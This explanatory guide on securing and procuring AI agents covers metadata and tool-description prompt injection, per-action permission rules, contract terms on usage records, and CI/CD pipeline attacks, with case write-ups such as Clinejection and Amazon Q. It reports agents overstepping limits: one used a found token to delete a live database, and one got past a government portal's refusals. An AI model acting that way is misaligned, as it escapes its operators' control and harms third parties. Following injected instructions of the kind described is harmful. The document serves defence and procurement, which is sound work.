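Each time the agent runs, it also creates metadata about its use, such as logs of when it ran and which tools it called, and the vendor may keep these records. They can reveal information about the office, whereas the risk with content metadata is that it can carry an attacker's instructions to the agent. The office therefore needs a separate promise from the vendor for each kind of metadata.

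### Fields that a filter on message bodies misses

Suppose the vendor's filter scans the body of each email and the text of each attachment. After the filter has finished, the harness adds the sender's name and the attachment's file name to the template that introduces the email to the model. The sender chose both names, so an attacker can put an instruction in either one without the filter scanning it. The attacker can also split an instruction between the subject line and the file name, and a filter that checks each field separately may pass both halves.

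Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated an attack of this kind in *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025). They put instructions in the titles of Google Calendar invitations. When the user later asked Google's Gemini assistant about the day's events, it read the titles and, in some demonstrations, then operated devices in the user's home. Google added defences before the researchers published.

A field that a clerk reads can still contain invisible text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a group of characters that mirror the Latin alphabet but display nothing. A sender can use them to write a sentence that some models can read but that looks like blank space to a clerk. The security company FireTail reported in September 2025 that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable to this attack, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude were not. The products that resisted it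 appeared to clean their input first, which any integrator can do.

### Handling each field

The office should first ask for a list of every field that reaches a model. The integrator can produce this list from the code that builds the context. The office can check it by putting a different harmless marker word in each field of a test email and asking to see the context the harness built. If the context contains a marker from a field that isn't on the list, the list is incomplete.

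The harness should then drop whatever the task does not need. For the office's two agents, the result might look like this.

| Field | Who can write it | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's display name | The sender | Nothing, because a clerk links the email to a case |
| Attachment's file name | The sender | A number that the harness assigns |
| Document title, author and comments | Anyone who has edited the file | Nothing |
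| Title and location of a calendar invitation | Whoever sends the invitation | Only the date and time |
| Issue title or commit message | Anyone who can report a bug or submit code | The full text, marked as untrusted |
| Tool description | The tool's supplier | The text that the office approved |

Some headers are dangerous even if no model reads them. An email's "Reply-To" header sets where replies go, and the sender can put any address there. A harness that uses that address could send a resident's payment details to a stranger without any prompt injection.

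Normalising the remaining text means converting it to a standard form and removing characters that have no legitimate use. The vendor has to choose carefully which characters to remove. Persian spelling, for example, uses an invisible character to separate parts of a word, so a harness that deletes every invisible character will misspell words in some residents' letters. Normalising also doesn't remove instructions written in plain English.

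Each remaining metadata field should have the same trust label as its source. If a stranger's attachment is untrusted, so is its file name, even after the case system has stored it. One email can need more than one label. The harness can trust the arrival time, which the office's own mail server records, but not the "Date" header, which the sender's computer supplies.

### Descriptions that tools supply about themselves

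Tool descriptions are harder to handle, because the planning model has to read them to use the tools. Many agents get them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. When the harness connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, and the harness typically copies all this into the context. This can happen before any email arrives, so a filter on incoming mail does not check the descriptions.

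In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how a supplier could abuse a tool's description. It built a tool that appeared to add two numbers, but whose description also contained instructions for the model to read private files and pass their contents as one of the inputs. The coding assistant Cursor followed them. In a second demonstration, a hostile tool's description changed how the agent used a legitimate messaging tool, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker. Requiring approval for each call to the hostile tool would not have stopped the second attack, because the tool did not have to run. The harness should therefore not load tools that the office does not use.

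*MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of attack, tested 20 models on 1,312 malicious cases built from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. More capable models were often more vulnerable, apparently because they follow instructions better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%.

Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the figures do not predict how an agent on sale today would behave. They are still a reason for the office to ask for a test of this specific attack. AgentDojo puts its attacks in the data that tools return, so a perfect score there is little evidence that an agent can resist hostile descriptions.

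The main defence is pinning. Someone at the office or the integrator reads and approves each tool description, and the harness stores the approved text. Every time the harness connects, it compares the supplier's current text with the stored copy. If they differ, it disables the tool until a person approves the change. The comparison has to include the descriptions of individual inputs, because the model reads those too.

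Check Point Research reported in August 2025 that once a user had approved an MCP server's configuration, Cursor continued to treat it as approved even after someone changed the command it ran. Cursor now requires new approval after any change.

A tool's code can change even when its description is pinned. In September 2025 Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an unofficial package that let agents send email. Its first 15 versions appeared to work normally, but the next one sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. An office whose agent used that package would have leaked every reply, even if the description had stayed the same. The vendor should therefore pin the code version too for tools it runs itself. It can't do this for a tool on someone else's server, so the office has to rely on that supplier or do without the tool.

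### Who controls the records of use

A buyer's rights to a record depend on how the contract classifies it. The GSA clause protects "Government Data", which consists of Data Inputs and Data Outputs. GSA's March draft counted "metadata" and "logs" as Data Outputs. The only exclusion was for technical data, such as token counts and processing times, that contained neither government data nor "government usage context".

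Vendors objected at a listening session in July, where some speakers complained that the government would own metadata they regarded as company property, according to FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say*. Vendors legitimately need these records to send bills, find faults and detect abuse.

GSA largely accepted the objection in the final clause. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that Data Outputs no longer include "technical system-level generated information", and Mondaq reads the new definition as excluding metadata and logs. Under the clause, the government also does not gain ownership of a contractor's existing products or materials developed for many customers. Mondaq notes that the listed examples include "service-generated data" and "analytics".

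The final text also defines Government Usage Context as a record that exists because the government used the model under the contract, and that shows how the government works or lets someone reasonably infer its non-public activities, workloads, priorities or methods. Several records can meet the definition together even if none does alone.

The definition closely follows a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed at the July session. She warned there that a ban on training does not cover everything a vendor can learn, because an agency's patterns of use reveal "what it values, and what it might need next". Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that she welcomed the final wording but said much work remained.

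| Category | Example at the office | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Data Inputs | A resident's letter, or a clerk's instruction | Full protection as Government Data |
| Data Outputs | A draft reply | Full protection as Government Data |
| Technical system-level information | The time the server took to answer | None as Government Data |
| Government Usage Context | A month of searches that together reveal a fraud inquiry | Depends on which duties in the clause use the term |

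Under full protection, the government owns the data, and the contractor must keep it separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ends, according to MeriTalk. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) adds that contractors may not sell the data to third parties or use it to inform advertising.

The last row of the table is uncertain because defining a term does not by itself protect the data it covers. In the March draft, usage context limited the exclusion, so a log that revealed the office's work remained Government Data. If the final clause works the same way, the fraud inquiry is protected. Otherwise, the vendor could argue that the searches are merely logs. The office can avoid this dispute by requiring the same protection for Government Usage Context as for Government Data, except for a short list of records that the vendor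 needs for billing and security.

The office should also specify that a copy of its data remains Government Data wherever it is stored. Otherwise a vendor might claim that a resident's letter lost its protection when the harness copied it into a log. Content metadata seems safer because the office submits an email's headers and file names with the email, which should make them Data Inputs.

Tillipman also asked GSA to say when a vendor may reuse a general lesson from its government work. The final clause lets contractors keep "general capability gains" that do not derive from or reveal Government Data. For example, a vendor might notice from its logs that benefit offices are overwhelmed every January, and design its next product and bid around that. If those logs are not Government Data, the vendor appears free to do so. An office that objects should restrict how the vendor may use the records,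 regardless of who owns them.

### Why patterns matter more in defence

If an army pay office's agent handles 300 questions about overseas allowances in a week, mostly from one battalion, the vendor could infer from the logs that the battalion is probably about to deploy. Each log entry may be harmless on its own, and the vendor wouldn't need to see any soldier's name. Even token counts could reveal a surge of work at an intelligence unit on a Saturday night.

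Armed forces have had this problem with other products. In January 2018, observers noticed that the fitness app Strava's world map of its users' exercise routes showed the outlines of military bases. Few of those routes would have revealed much on their own.

A defence buyer should therefore limit how the vendor can combine records. The contract can require the vendor to bill on monthly totals instead of hourly use by account, and forbid the vendor to combine the pay office's records with those of other military customers. On a closed network, the buyer can require that the product send the vendor no usage records. The Pentagon's September software instruction protects data and prompts, but a count of prompts is neither, so the contract should mention usage records by name.

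### Logs that investigators need and attackers can use

If a hostile email makes the agent send out a case record, investigators need to know exactly what input the model received. The log therefore needs to include the full context, with the metadata fields and the tool descriptions in use that day, as well as the tool calls and approvals. It also needs to keep the email as it was before normalisation, which may remove the attack.

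Such a log is also a second copy of the office's most sensitive records, so anyone who steals it gets the case files without having to attack the agent. The log includes the hostile email too, and if the office uses an AI model to summarise its logs, that model may follow the attacker's instructions. The office should treat logs as untrusted content and should not give tools to any model that reads them.

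One compromise is to keep two logs. The vendor's support staff can read a short log that records the time, tool, version and case number. A full log stays encrypted in the office's own storage, and opening it requires two people and a stated reason. This fits the GSA clause, which Will reports allows support and security providers to access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. But the vendor will diagnose faults more slowly.

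The office also has to set a retention period for the logs. Under the clause, an incident involving Government Data triggers a 90-day duty to preserve evidence, according to The Legal 500. But if the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days and the office discovers the leak after 60, there may be nothing left to preserve. A longer period helps investigators but also increases what a thief could take. Six months for the full log would be a reasonable starting point for the benefits office, though no rule sets that figure.

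At the end of the contract, the vendor must delete Government Data, including copies in caches, indexes and backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. The Legal 500 advises contractors to settle any conflict with record-retention rules in advance. Before the vendor deletes the logs, the office therefore needs to export those it must keep by law.

### Wording for each direction

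The office can test most of what a vendor states about incoming metadata by using marker words and an altered tool description. It cannot test from outside what the vendor does with usage records, so checking statements about usage records needs an auditor who can inspect the vendor's storage and access logs.

For content metadata, the vendor could sign this:

> On 1 March 2027, the planning model in version 4.2 of the correspondence agent received no metadata from emails, attachments or case records. The model that reads emails received only the metadata fields listed in Annex D, after the harness had removed the invisible characters listed in the same annex. The harness gave each field the same trust label as its source. It loaded a tool only if the tool's description and input list matched the approved text in Annex A. If either had changed, the harness disabled the tool until a named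 administrator at the office approved the new text. Instructions in a listed field could still distort a summary or draft. We will issue a new statement before we change any of these limits.

For usage records, it could sign this:

> On 1 March 2027, we and the subcontractors named in Annex E held only the usage records listed there, and none older than the period stated for each. Only staff in the listed roles could read them, and we recorded each access. Since the contract began, we have used these records only for billing, support and security. We have not used them to train models, sold them, combined them with other customers' records or analysed them to learn about the office's activities or plans. We can still see from the billing records how much the office uses the agent each month. In the attached report, the auditor describes how it checked these statements and which it could not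 confirm.

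## What can a vendor attest about permission for each action?

The model can request the wrong action even when the harness isolates a hostile email and strips its metadata. Per-action permissioning means checking each tool call and its arguments against a rule, or having a person approve them, before the call runs. The arguments are the details the model supplies, such as a case number, a recipient or the text of a reply.

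Almost any vendor could truthfully state that its agent "acts only with authorisation", because even an agent that logs in with a clerk's password has authorisation of a kind. The buyer needs to know what the product checks before each call and where it does so.

### One reply, from request to log

Suppose the agent has drafted a reply to the resident whose payment is late, and the model outputs a request for the harness to send it. The harness first signs in to the mail system as the correspondence agent, using an account that belongs to no employee. If it used a clerk's account, the mail system's log would show that the clerk had sent the reply. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people commonly give agents their own credentials, which leaves gaps in accountability, particularly for payments and health information.

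The call should also identify the person the agent is acting for. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes between agents that act for a user, whose identity accompanies the work, and agents that run with no active user. The office's agent could be either, since a resident's email starts the work but the resident has no rights in the case system. The sensible choice is to name the clerk who linked the email to the case. The agent can then do only what its own account and that clerk's role both permit. Otherwise, a clerk who is not allowed to open a colleague's confidential case could ask the agent to open it for her.

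Next, the harness obtains a credential, usually a token, which is a piece of data that the mail system accepts as proof of permission. A good token covers one task on one case and expires within minutes. Many agents use a permanent key instead. According to NIST, such a key doesn't prove who is using it, gives broad access, and is often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. A technique called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a separate secret key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. In September NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting tokens, which a buyer can cite in a contract.

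Code outside the model then compares the call with the office's rules. A rule in the model's instructions cannot replace this check, because the model may not follow it. The vendor also has to decide what happens when the checking software fails. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from the authorisation company Permit.io, explains that the system can either halt the work or continue without the check, and that both options have drawbacks. The benefits office should choose to halt, since late replies do less damage than unchecked ones.

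If a rule requires approval, the harness holds the call until a clerk decides. Once the call is allowed, the mail system sends the reply, and the harness records the call, the rule that allowed it and the name of any approver. Without the rule and the approver's name, an investigator could see that a reply went out but not why.

The mail system should also keep its own log. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga advises organisations to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim and to rely on the log of the system that received the request. The office can compare the mail system's log with the harness's log. If a message appears only in the mail system's log, the agent has found a way to send email without passing the checks.

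### Why access granted once is weaker

The five nations' agencies warned against checking an agent's permissions only at the start of a session. If the office grants access at nine and a hostile email arrives at ten, every call the email provokes will go through without another check. Checking each call also accounts for changes during the day, such as a clerk leaving the case or an administrator suspending the agent.

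Checking more often achieves little if the check covers only the tool's name. A reply to the resident and a reply to an attacker both use the "send" tool and differ only in the recipient, so the check has to cover the arguments too.

Access inherited from an employee causes a different problem. A senior clerk may be able to open 40,000 case files because she might need any of them. The office relies on her training, judgement and wish to keep her job to limit what she opens. An agent that runs under her account has the same access without those restraints, and it can read thousands of files before anyone notices. NIST similarly notes that agents running on an employee's own computer can impersonate the employee and use all of their access.

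An approval can also be too loose. Suppose the clerk clicks yes to the question "Send the payment date to the resident?" The call itself contains a recipient, a subject line, a text and two attachments, so the clerk has approved a description of the call without seeing the call. If the model wrote that description, the hostile email may have influenced the wording. The content could also change afterwards, for example if the agent revises the draft while it waits.

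To ensure that the call that runs is the one the clerk approved, the harness can show the clerk the actual arguments and compute a hash from them, including the contents of any attachment. A hash is a short code that changes if any of the data changes. Just before the call runs, the harness computes the hash again and asks for a new approval if the two differ. Each approval should work once and expire after a short time. An "always allow" button would turn approval for each action back into access for a whole session.

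Clerks who see too many approval requests may stop reading them, so vendors look for ways to ask less often. NIST mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance. A plan can still protect the office if it lists the arguments for each action, such as 30 named recipients and the exact text each will receive. A plan that lists only "send this week's replies" lets the model choose the recipients and the text.

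### Progent, a language for writing the rules

*Progent* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows how an integrator can put such rules into software. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. The rules are written in a language based on JSON Schema, a common format for describing what data may contain, so a condition can require a recipient to equal one address or an amount to stay below a limit. A rule can also specify a fallback for when the software blocks a call, such as returning an error to the model or asking a person.

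The integrator adds Progent by wrapping the agent's tools. When the model requests a tool, the wrapper runs it only if the rules allow the call. Progent can also run as a proxy between an existing agent and its model, so the integrator doesn't have to rebuild the agent.

Shi and colleagues reported that Progent lowered attack success rates to 0% on AgentDojo and two other benchmarks while the agents remained about as useful. The result is less dated than most from 2025 because Progent uses ordinary code to block forbidden calls, whichever model requests them. But suitable rules are much easier to write for a benchmark, which has a fixed set of tools and tasks, than for an office that receives letters on all kinds of subjects.

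A vendor may offer to have a language model write the rules. In Progent's optional mode for this, a model drafts rules for each request and considers whether to change them after a tool returns a result. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a hostile tool result could lead the model to relax the rules. The paper also calls hand-written rules error-prone, although Progent includes tools that check them for type errors and overlapping conditions. Hand-written rules are still the better choice for the benefits office, because a clerk and an engineer can read them before the agent starts and nothing in an email can alter them. The vendor should disclose any function that changes the rules automatically.

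Larger companies now sell controls of this type. In September, Jadhav (2026) reported in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines runtime controls on an agent's identity, authority and access with optional hardware monitoring. As with CaMeL's policy checks, the protection from any such product depends on the rules the integrator loads into it.

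### Rules for the benefits office

A first policy for the correspondence agent could fit on five lines. The version here is simplified, but a language such as Progent's could express it.

```
ALLOW   read_case(case)             if case is assigned
ALLOW   send_reply(case, to, text)  if case is assigned and to = address_on_file(case)
FORBID  delete_record(any record)
ASK     close_case(case, reason)    if case is assigned
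FORBID  everything else
```

A case is "assigned" once a clerk has linked it to the email that the agent is answering. The harness itself has to look up the address on file in the case system, because if the model supplied both the recipient and the address to compare it with, the two would always match. The last line blocks any tool that someone connects later without writing a rule for it.

The table applies the policy to some calls the model might request.

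| Requested call | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Read the assigned case | Runs it |
| Read another case, whose number appears in the attachment | Refuses |
| Send the reply to a new address given in the email | Refuses |
| Send the reply to the address on file, with the wrong payment date | Runs it, because no rule covers the text |
| Delete a letter that the resident sent twice | Refuses, although deletion would do no harm |
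| Close the assigned case | Shows a clerk the case and the reason, and waits |

An office that wants a clerk to read every reply can change ALLOW to ASK on the second line. That would catch some of the wrong dates but take up a clerk's time for each letter.

As a backup, the office should also remove the right to delete from the agent's account in the case system.

### Two incidents with no reported attacker

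On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a US company that makes booking software for car rental firms. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* reports the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It searched for another credential, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

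PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, but nothing outside the model enforced them. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. According to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, he said in his published account that he had no idea the token also allowed every other operation, including deletion.

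Railway's account matches on the main technical points. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes that the agent found a long-lived token and used an old route into Railway's systems. That route carried out any authenticated deletion immediately, whereas customers who deleted something through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway later recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the company extended the 48-hour period to the route the agent had used.

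A token limited to web domains would have prevented the loss, and so would an approval step at Railway. A rule in the harness might not have, because the agent sent the deletion as a typed command, and a rule that blocked only a tool called "delete" would have missed it. Reliable rules are very hard to write for a tool that can run any command, and the IT team's agent may need such a tool. The office therefore has to limit the credentials that agent can reach and have the receiving systems check its requests too. An undo period is also worth requiring, since it helps whatever the cause of the mistake.

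The second incident involved a government system whose owner had not deployed the agent. On 18 June 2026, during an internal test of its models' abilities, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, at first denied the agent some of the information. The agent got around the restrictions, opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The Australian government said that the agent had not accessed any individual's medical data.

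OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government is investigating why its systems failed to detect the intrusion.

How the agent got in is not public, so nobody outside can say which check would have stopped it. The incident still gives buyers a reason to ask what their agent does after a refusal. If a harness returns "access denied" and lets the model keep trying, the model can look for another route. A safer harness would stop the task after a set number of refusals and alert a person. It would also let the agent connect only to approved addresses, so the agent could not try other routes across the internet.

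There were other cases in 2026. Writing in TechRadar, the Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts that four AI developers published between July and October of agents acting without authorisation during training or evaluation. About half of those incidents affected an outside party. His own tally is over 80, though his company sells security services and so benefits from concern about the problem. The figures do not show how often agents act without authorisation, because nobody has published the number of tasks they completed without incident.

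In practices published in October, NIST and two other US agencies tell developers to design controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", National Law Review reports. A vendor that tests its permission checks only with hostile emails therefore misses a likely cause of failure. It should also give the agent an ordinary task that it cannot finish with its own permissions, leave a spare credential where the agent can find it, and see whether the agent uses it.

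### How far OAuth and MCP help

If the receiving system has to check each request, the request must include which agent sent it, for whom and with what limits. OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, can provide much of this information. The office's identity system issues the agent a token that lists its permissions, called scopes, so no clerk has to give the agent a password. The case system checks the token when a request arrives.

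*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as the Model Context Protocol's primary method for authorising agents. A vendor that supports both can therefore give its agent an expiring token and a separate identity without designing its own method.

But an ordinary scope is often too broad for the office's policy. For example, a scope called "read cases" would normally cover every case. NIST lists several newer specifications that add detail.

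| Specification | What it could add at the office |
|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | A token that permits reading one numbered case |
| Transaction Tokens | A record of the original permission that travels with the work from agent to agent, so that each receives no more access than it needs |
| AuthZEN | A standard way for the harness to ask a separate service whether a call may run |

A vendor can truthfully claim to support OAuth and MCP without using either. The office should ask to see a real token from the product, with the secret parts removed, and check which cases and actions it covers and when it expires.

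MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets an agent ask the user for more information. This helps when a request is unclear, but an agent could also ask a clerk for her password and then impersonate her. NIST notes that the protocol includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way. The harness should block such requests, and the office should tell clerks never to answer them.

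An agent can show valid authentication even when nobody has verified the user's specific intent, a problem Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov raised at an October conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. For example, a correct token could prove that a clerk had let the agent work on a case, but not that she wanted the case closed.

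NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is studying how to apply these standards to agents. In the February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to define least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to connect its identity to the person who approves its actions. Comments closed on 2 April, and NIST received more than 600 responses.

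NIST has since published a summary of the comments and, on 27 October, ten design principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that the principles treat each agent as a separate, accountable identity with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations, followed by a practice guide with worked examples.

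In mid-November NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments", so a vendor cannot yet truthfully claim to follow a finished NIST standard for agent identity. It can say how its product meets each of the ten principles and where it falls short, and the shortfalls will probably be more useful to know.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

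Suppose the office later adds a rule that lets the agent update residents' contact details. An attacker emails a false change of address for the resident. The agent changes the address on file, which the new rule permits. The old rule lets it send a summary of the case to the address on file, so it sends the summary to the attacker without breaking either rule.

The office can close this gap with a rule that depends on earlier actions. For example, after the agent changes an address, the harness could block anything from being sent there until a clerk confirms the change by phone. The trust labels described earlier would also help if the case system kept the "untrusted" label on the new address.

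Other sequences are harmful because the agent repeats a permitted action many times. An agent might send one resident 60 reminders in a night, or read 200 assigned cases over a month and compile a list of everyone who receives a disability payment. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user is authorised to see the result. The office can limit how many messages the agent sends each resident and forbid it to carry information from one case to another.

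Someone has to think of each of these rules in advance. An agent with five tools can make 625 sequences of four calls (5⁴), and an agent with 20 tools can make 160,000 (20⁴), even without counting variations in the arguments. No vendor can review them all, so it cannot truthfully promise that the permitted actions are harmless in every combination. The office can reduce the number of combinations by leaving out tools it rarely needs.

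Rules on tool calls, like input isolation, do not protect the text of a reply from manipulation. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* names this as a primary limitation of Progent.

### Wording for an attestation

As with the limit on case records, testers can send calls directly to the harness, for example with an expired token or a recipient who is not on file. They can approve a reply, change one word and see whether the harness still sends it. They can also switch off the service that checks the rules and check that no calls run.

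The statement should make no promise about the agent's account in the case system, which the office controls. If the tests succeed, the vendor could sign this:

> On 1 March 2027, version 4.2 of the correspondence agent ran under its own account and held no employee's credentials. Before each tool call, code outside the model checked the tool and all its arguments against the policy in Annex F, and refused any call that the policy did not allow. If this check was unavailable, no call ran. Each credential covered one case and expired when the task ended or after one hour, whichever came first. Where the policy required approval, the harness showed a clerk the exact arguments, and ran an approved call only once and only if those arguments had not changed. After three refusals in one task, the harness stopped the task and alerted the office. It logged every call, refusal and approval where the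 agent could not alter the record. The attached report describes our tests of these limits, including tasks that the agent could not complete with its own permissions. This statement covers only the tools in Annex A. The office sets the permissions of the agent's account in the case system, and we have not verified them. An allowed action may still be wrong, and a series of allowed actions may still cause harm. We will issue a new statement before we change any of these limits.

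## Where should an agent's reach end in a software build pipeline?

When the office's IT team asks the agent to fix a bug, the continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline can carry the agent's work into software that thousands of people use.

Suppose the team maintains the website where residents apply for benefits. Its code is in a repository, a shared store that keeps every past version. People report faults in posts called issues and submit fixes as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer can merge into the main version. Opening an issue, submitting a pull request or merging one can start a workflow, a set of jobs that run on a temporary computer called a runner. One job might test the change, another build the website, and a third publish it. The publishing job needs a credential, called a secret, to replace the live site.

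Jobs in a conventional pipeline run fixed scripts, but many teams now add agents that sort issues, review pull requests or write fixes. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) counted the workflow files on the code-hosting site GitHub that referred to such agents in September 2026, and found about 30,300 for Anthropic's Claude Code, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI.

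Anyone with a free account can open an issue or pull request in a public repository, and the agent will read it, including its title and commit messages. The job that runs the agent may also have secrets and a tool that can run any command. This is the "lethal trifecta" again, but here the attacker may be able to change software on other people's computers. A private repository reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a clerk may paste outside text, such as a resident's complaint, into an issue.

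The agent works in the office's own pipeline, where an attack would affect the benefits website and its users. The vendor builds the agent in its own pipeline, and an attack there could deliver an altered harness to every customer at once. The office controls most of the settings in its own pipeline but can see almost nothing in the vendor's, so it needs a separate attestation for each.

### Four cases from 2025 and 2026

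In July 2025 an attacker altered Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, before Amazon shipped it. Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2025) explained that its build service could run code from a stranger's pull request, and that this code could read the repository's access token from the runner's memory. The token had broader permissions than it should have, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The attacker used the token to add code to the repository, and the next release included that code automatically. The extension had nearly one million installs, according to tagletech's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025), a repost of a press story.

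Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the code an attacker added to the extension was meant to make the assistant delete users' files and cloud resources, but a syntax error prevented it from working. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released a clean version. An ordinary flaw had let the attacker put instructions for an agent into the finished product without having to fool an agent in Amazon's pipeline. Two boundaries were missing: outsiders could start a build that had a powerful token, and apparently no reviewer had to approve the new code before its release.

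In December 2025 the security company Aikido described a flaw in an agent running inside a pipeline, in Google's own repository for Gemini CLI. Daelman explains in *PromptPwnd* that the workflow put the text of each new issue into the agent's prompt, while the same job had a Google Cloud token, a key for the model and a GitHub token that could edit issues. Aikido used a private copy with test credentials and got the agent to publish those credentials in an issue. Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido's report. Daelman says the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, though Aikido has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells a scanner that looks for the pattern.

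Cline, another coding assistant, added an agent that month to sort the issues in its public repository. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run any command. In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explains how an attacker could use the agent to reach Cline's releases. The agent's job could not change the code, but it shared a cache, a store of downloaded components that jobs reuse to save time, with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. An attacker could use the agent to plant altered components in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal that job's publishing credentials. Those credentials also worked for the main product, which had reached 5 million installs by Cline's count.

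Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no answer from Cline until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes. Two days later it wrongly told him that it had revoked every old publishing credential. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) writes that staff had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version. On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised release. The release installed an extra, harmless program and remained the current version for about eight hours. Cline has since stopped using caches in any job with publishing credentials, and says that future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands.

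In April 2026, researcher Aonan Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University disclosed "Comment and Control", a prompt injection attack that worked against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that titles, issues and comments could make the agents reveal credentials from the repositories where they ran. As in the Gemini CLI case, each agent handled outside text in the same place as secrets and powerful tools.

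All three companies confirmed the findings, but none announced a change to that design. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added warnings to the model's instructions and that Anthropic had blocked one command. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation. According to Guan's account, reposted by ThreatCluster, Anthropic also said its security review tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". This statement is useful to buyers because a vendor that builds on the tool can hardly promise more than its developer does.

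### Boundaries inside the pipeline

The IT team should first limit who can start the agent. By default, Claude Code's and Codex's GitHub actions run only for people who can already change the repository, but Cline had switched this check off. Wang, Hou and colleagues (*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, 2026) examined 1,033 reusable AI components for GitHub workflows and found an explicit check on the caller's identity in only 21. They also found 881 workflows in which outside text could reach a model and influence what happened next. Of these, 362 had an effective guard, but the team that wrote the workflow had added one in only 56.

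Such a check can fail. In January 2026, Wiz's *CodeBreach* described how a faulty filter on who could start builds had exposed some of AWS's own repositories. AWS (2026) fixed the filter and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaw. Checking who starts the agent also doesn't check who wrote the text it reads. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, Khan describes an attacker who waits for a maintainer to assign a harmless issue to GitHub's Copilot agent, then immediately rewrites the issue. The agent should therefore work from a copy of the text as the maintainer approved it.

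Outsiders must not be able to write the agent's standing instructions either. Many coding agents load these from files in the repository, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Isbarov and colleagues showed that if a pull request adds or changes such a file, some workflows load the proposed version before anyone has accepted it. The outsider can then instruct the agent that reviews their code. The researchers tried 11 attack scenarios on live workflows for agents from four providers, and at least one serious attack worked against each provider. They used the providers' published configurations, except that they changed Gemini's trigger to make secrets available to outsiders' pull requests. The office can keep outsiders from changing the agent's instructions by loading instruction files only from the main version.

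A read-only token would have stopped the attacker in the Amazon Q case from adding code to the repository. Read-only access to the code was not enough at Cline, where the agent's job could still write to a shared cache. The team should list everything the agent's job can write to and a later job will read, including caches and stored files.

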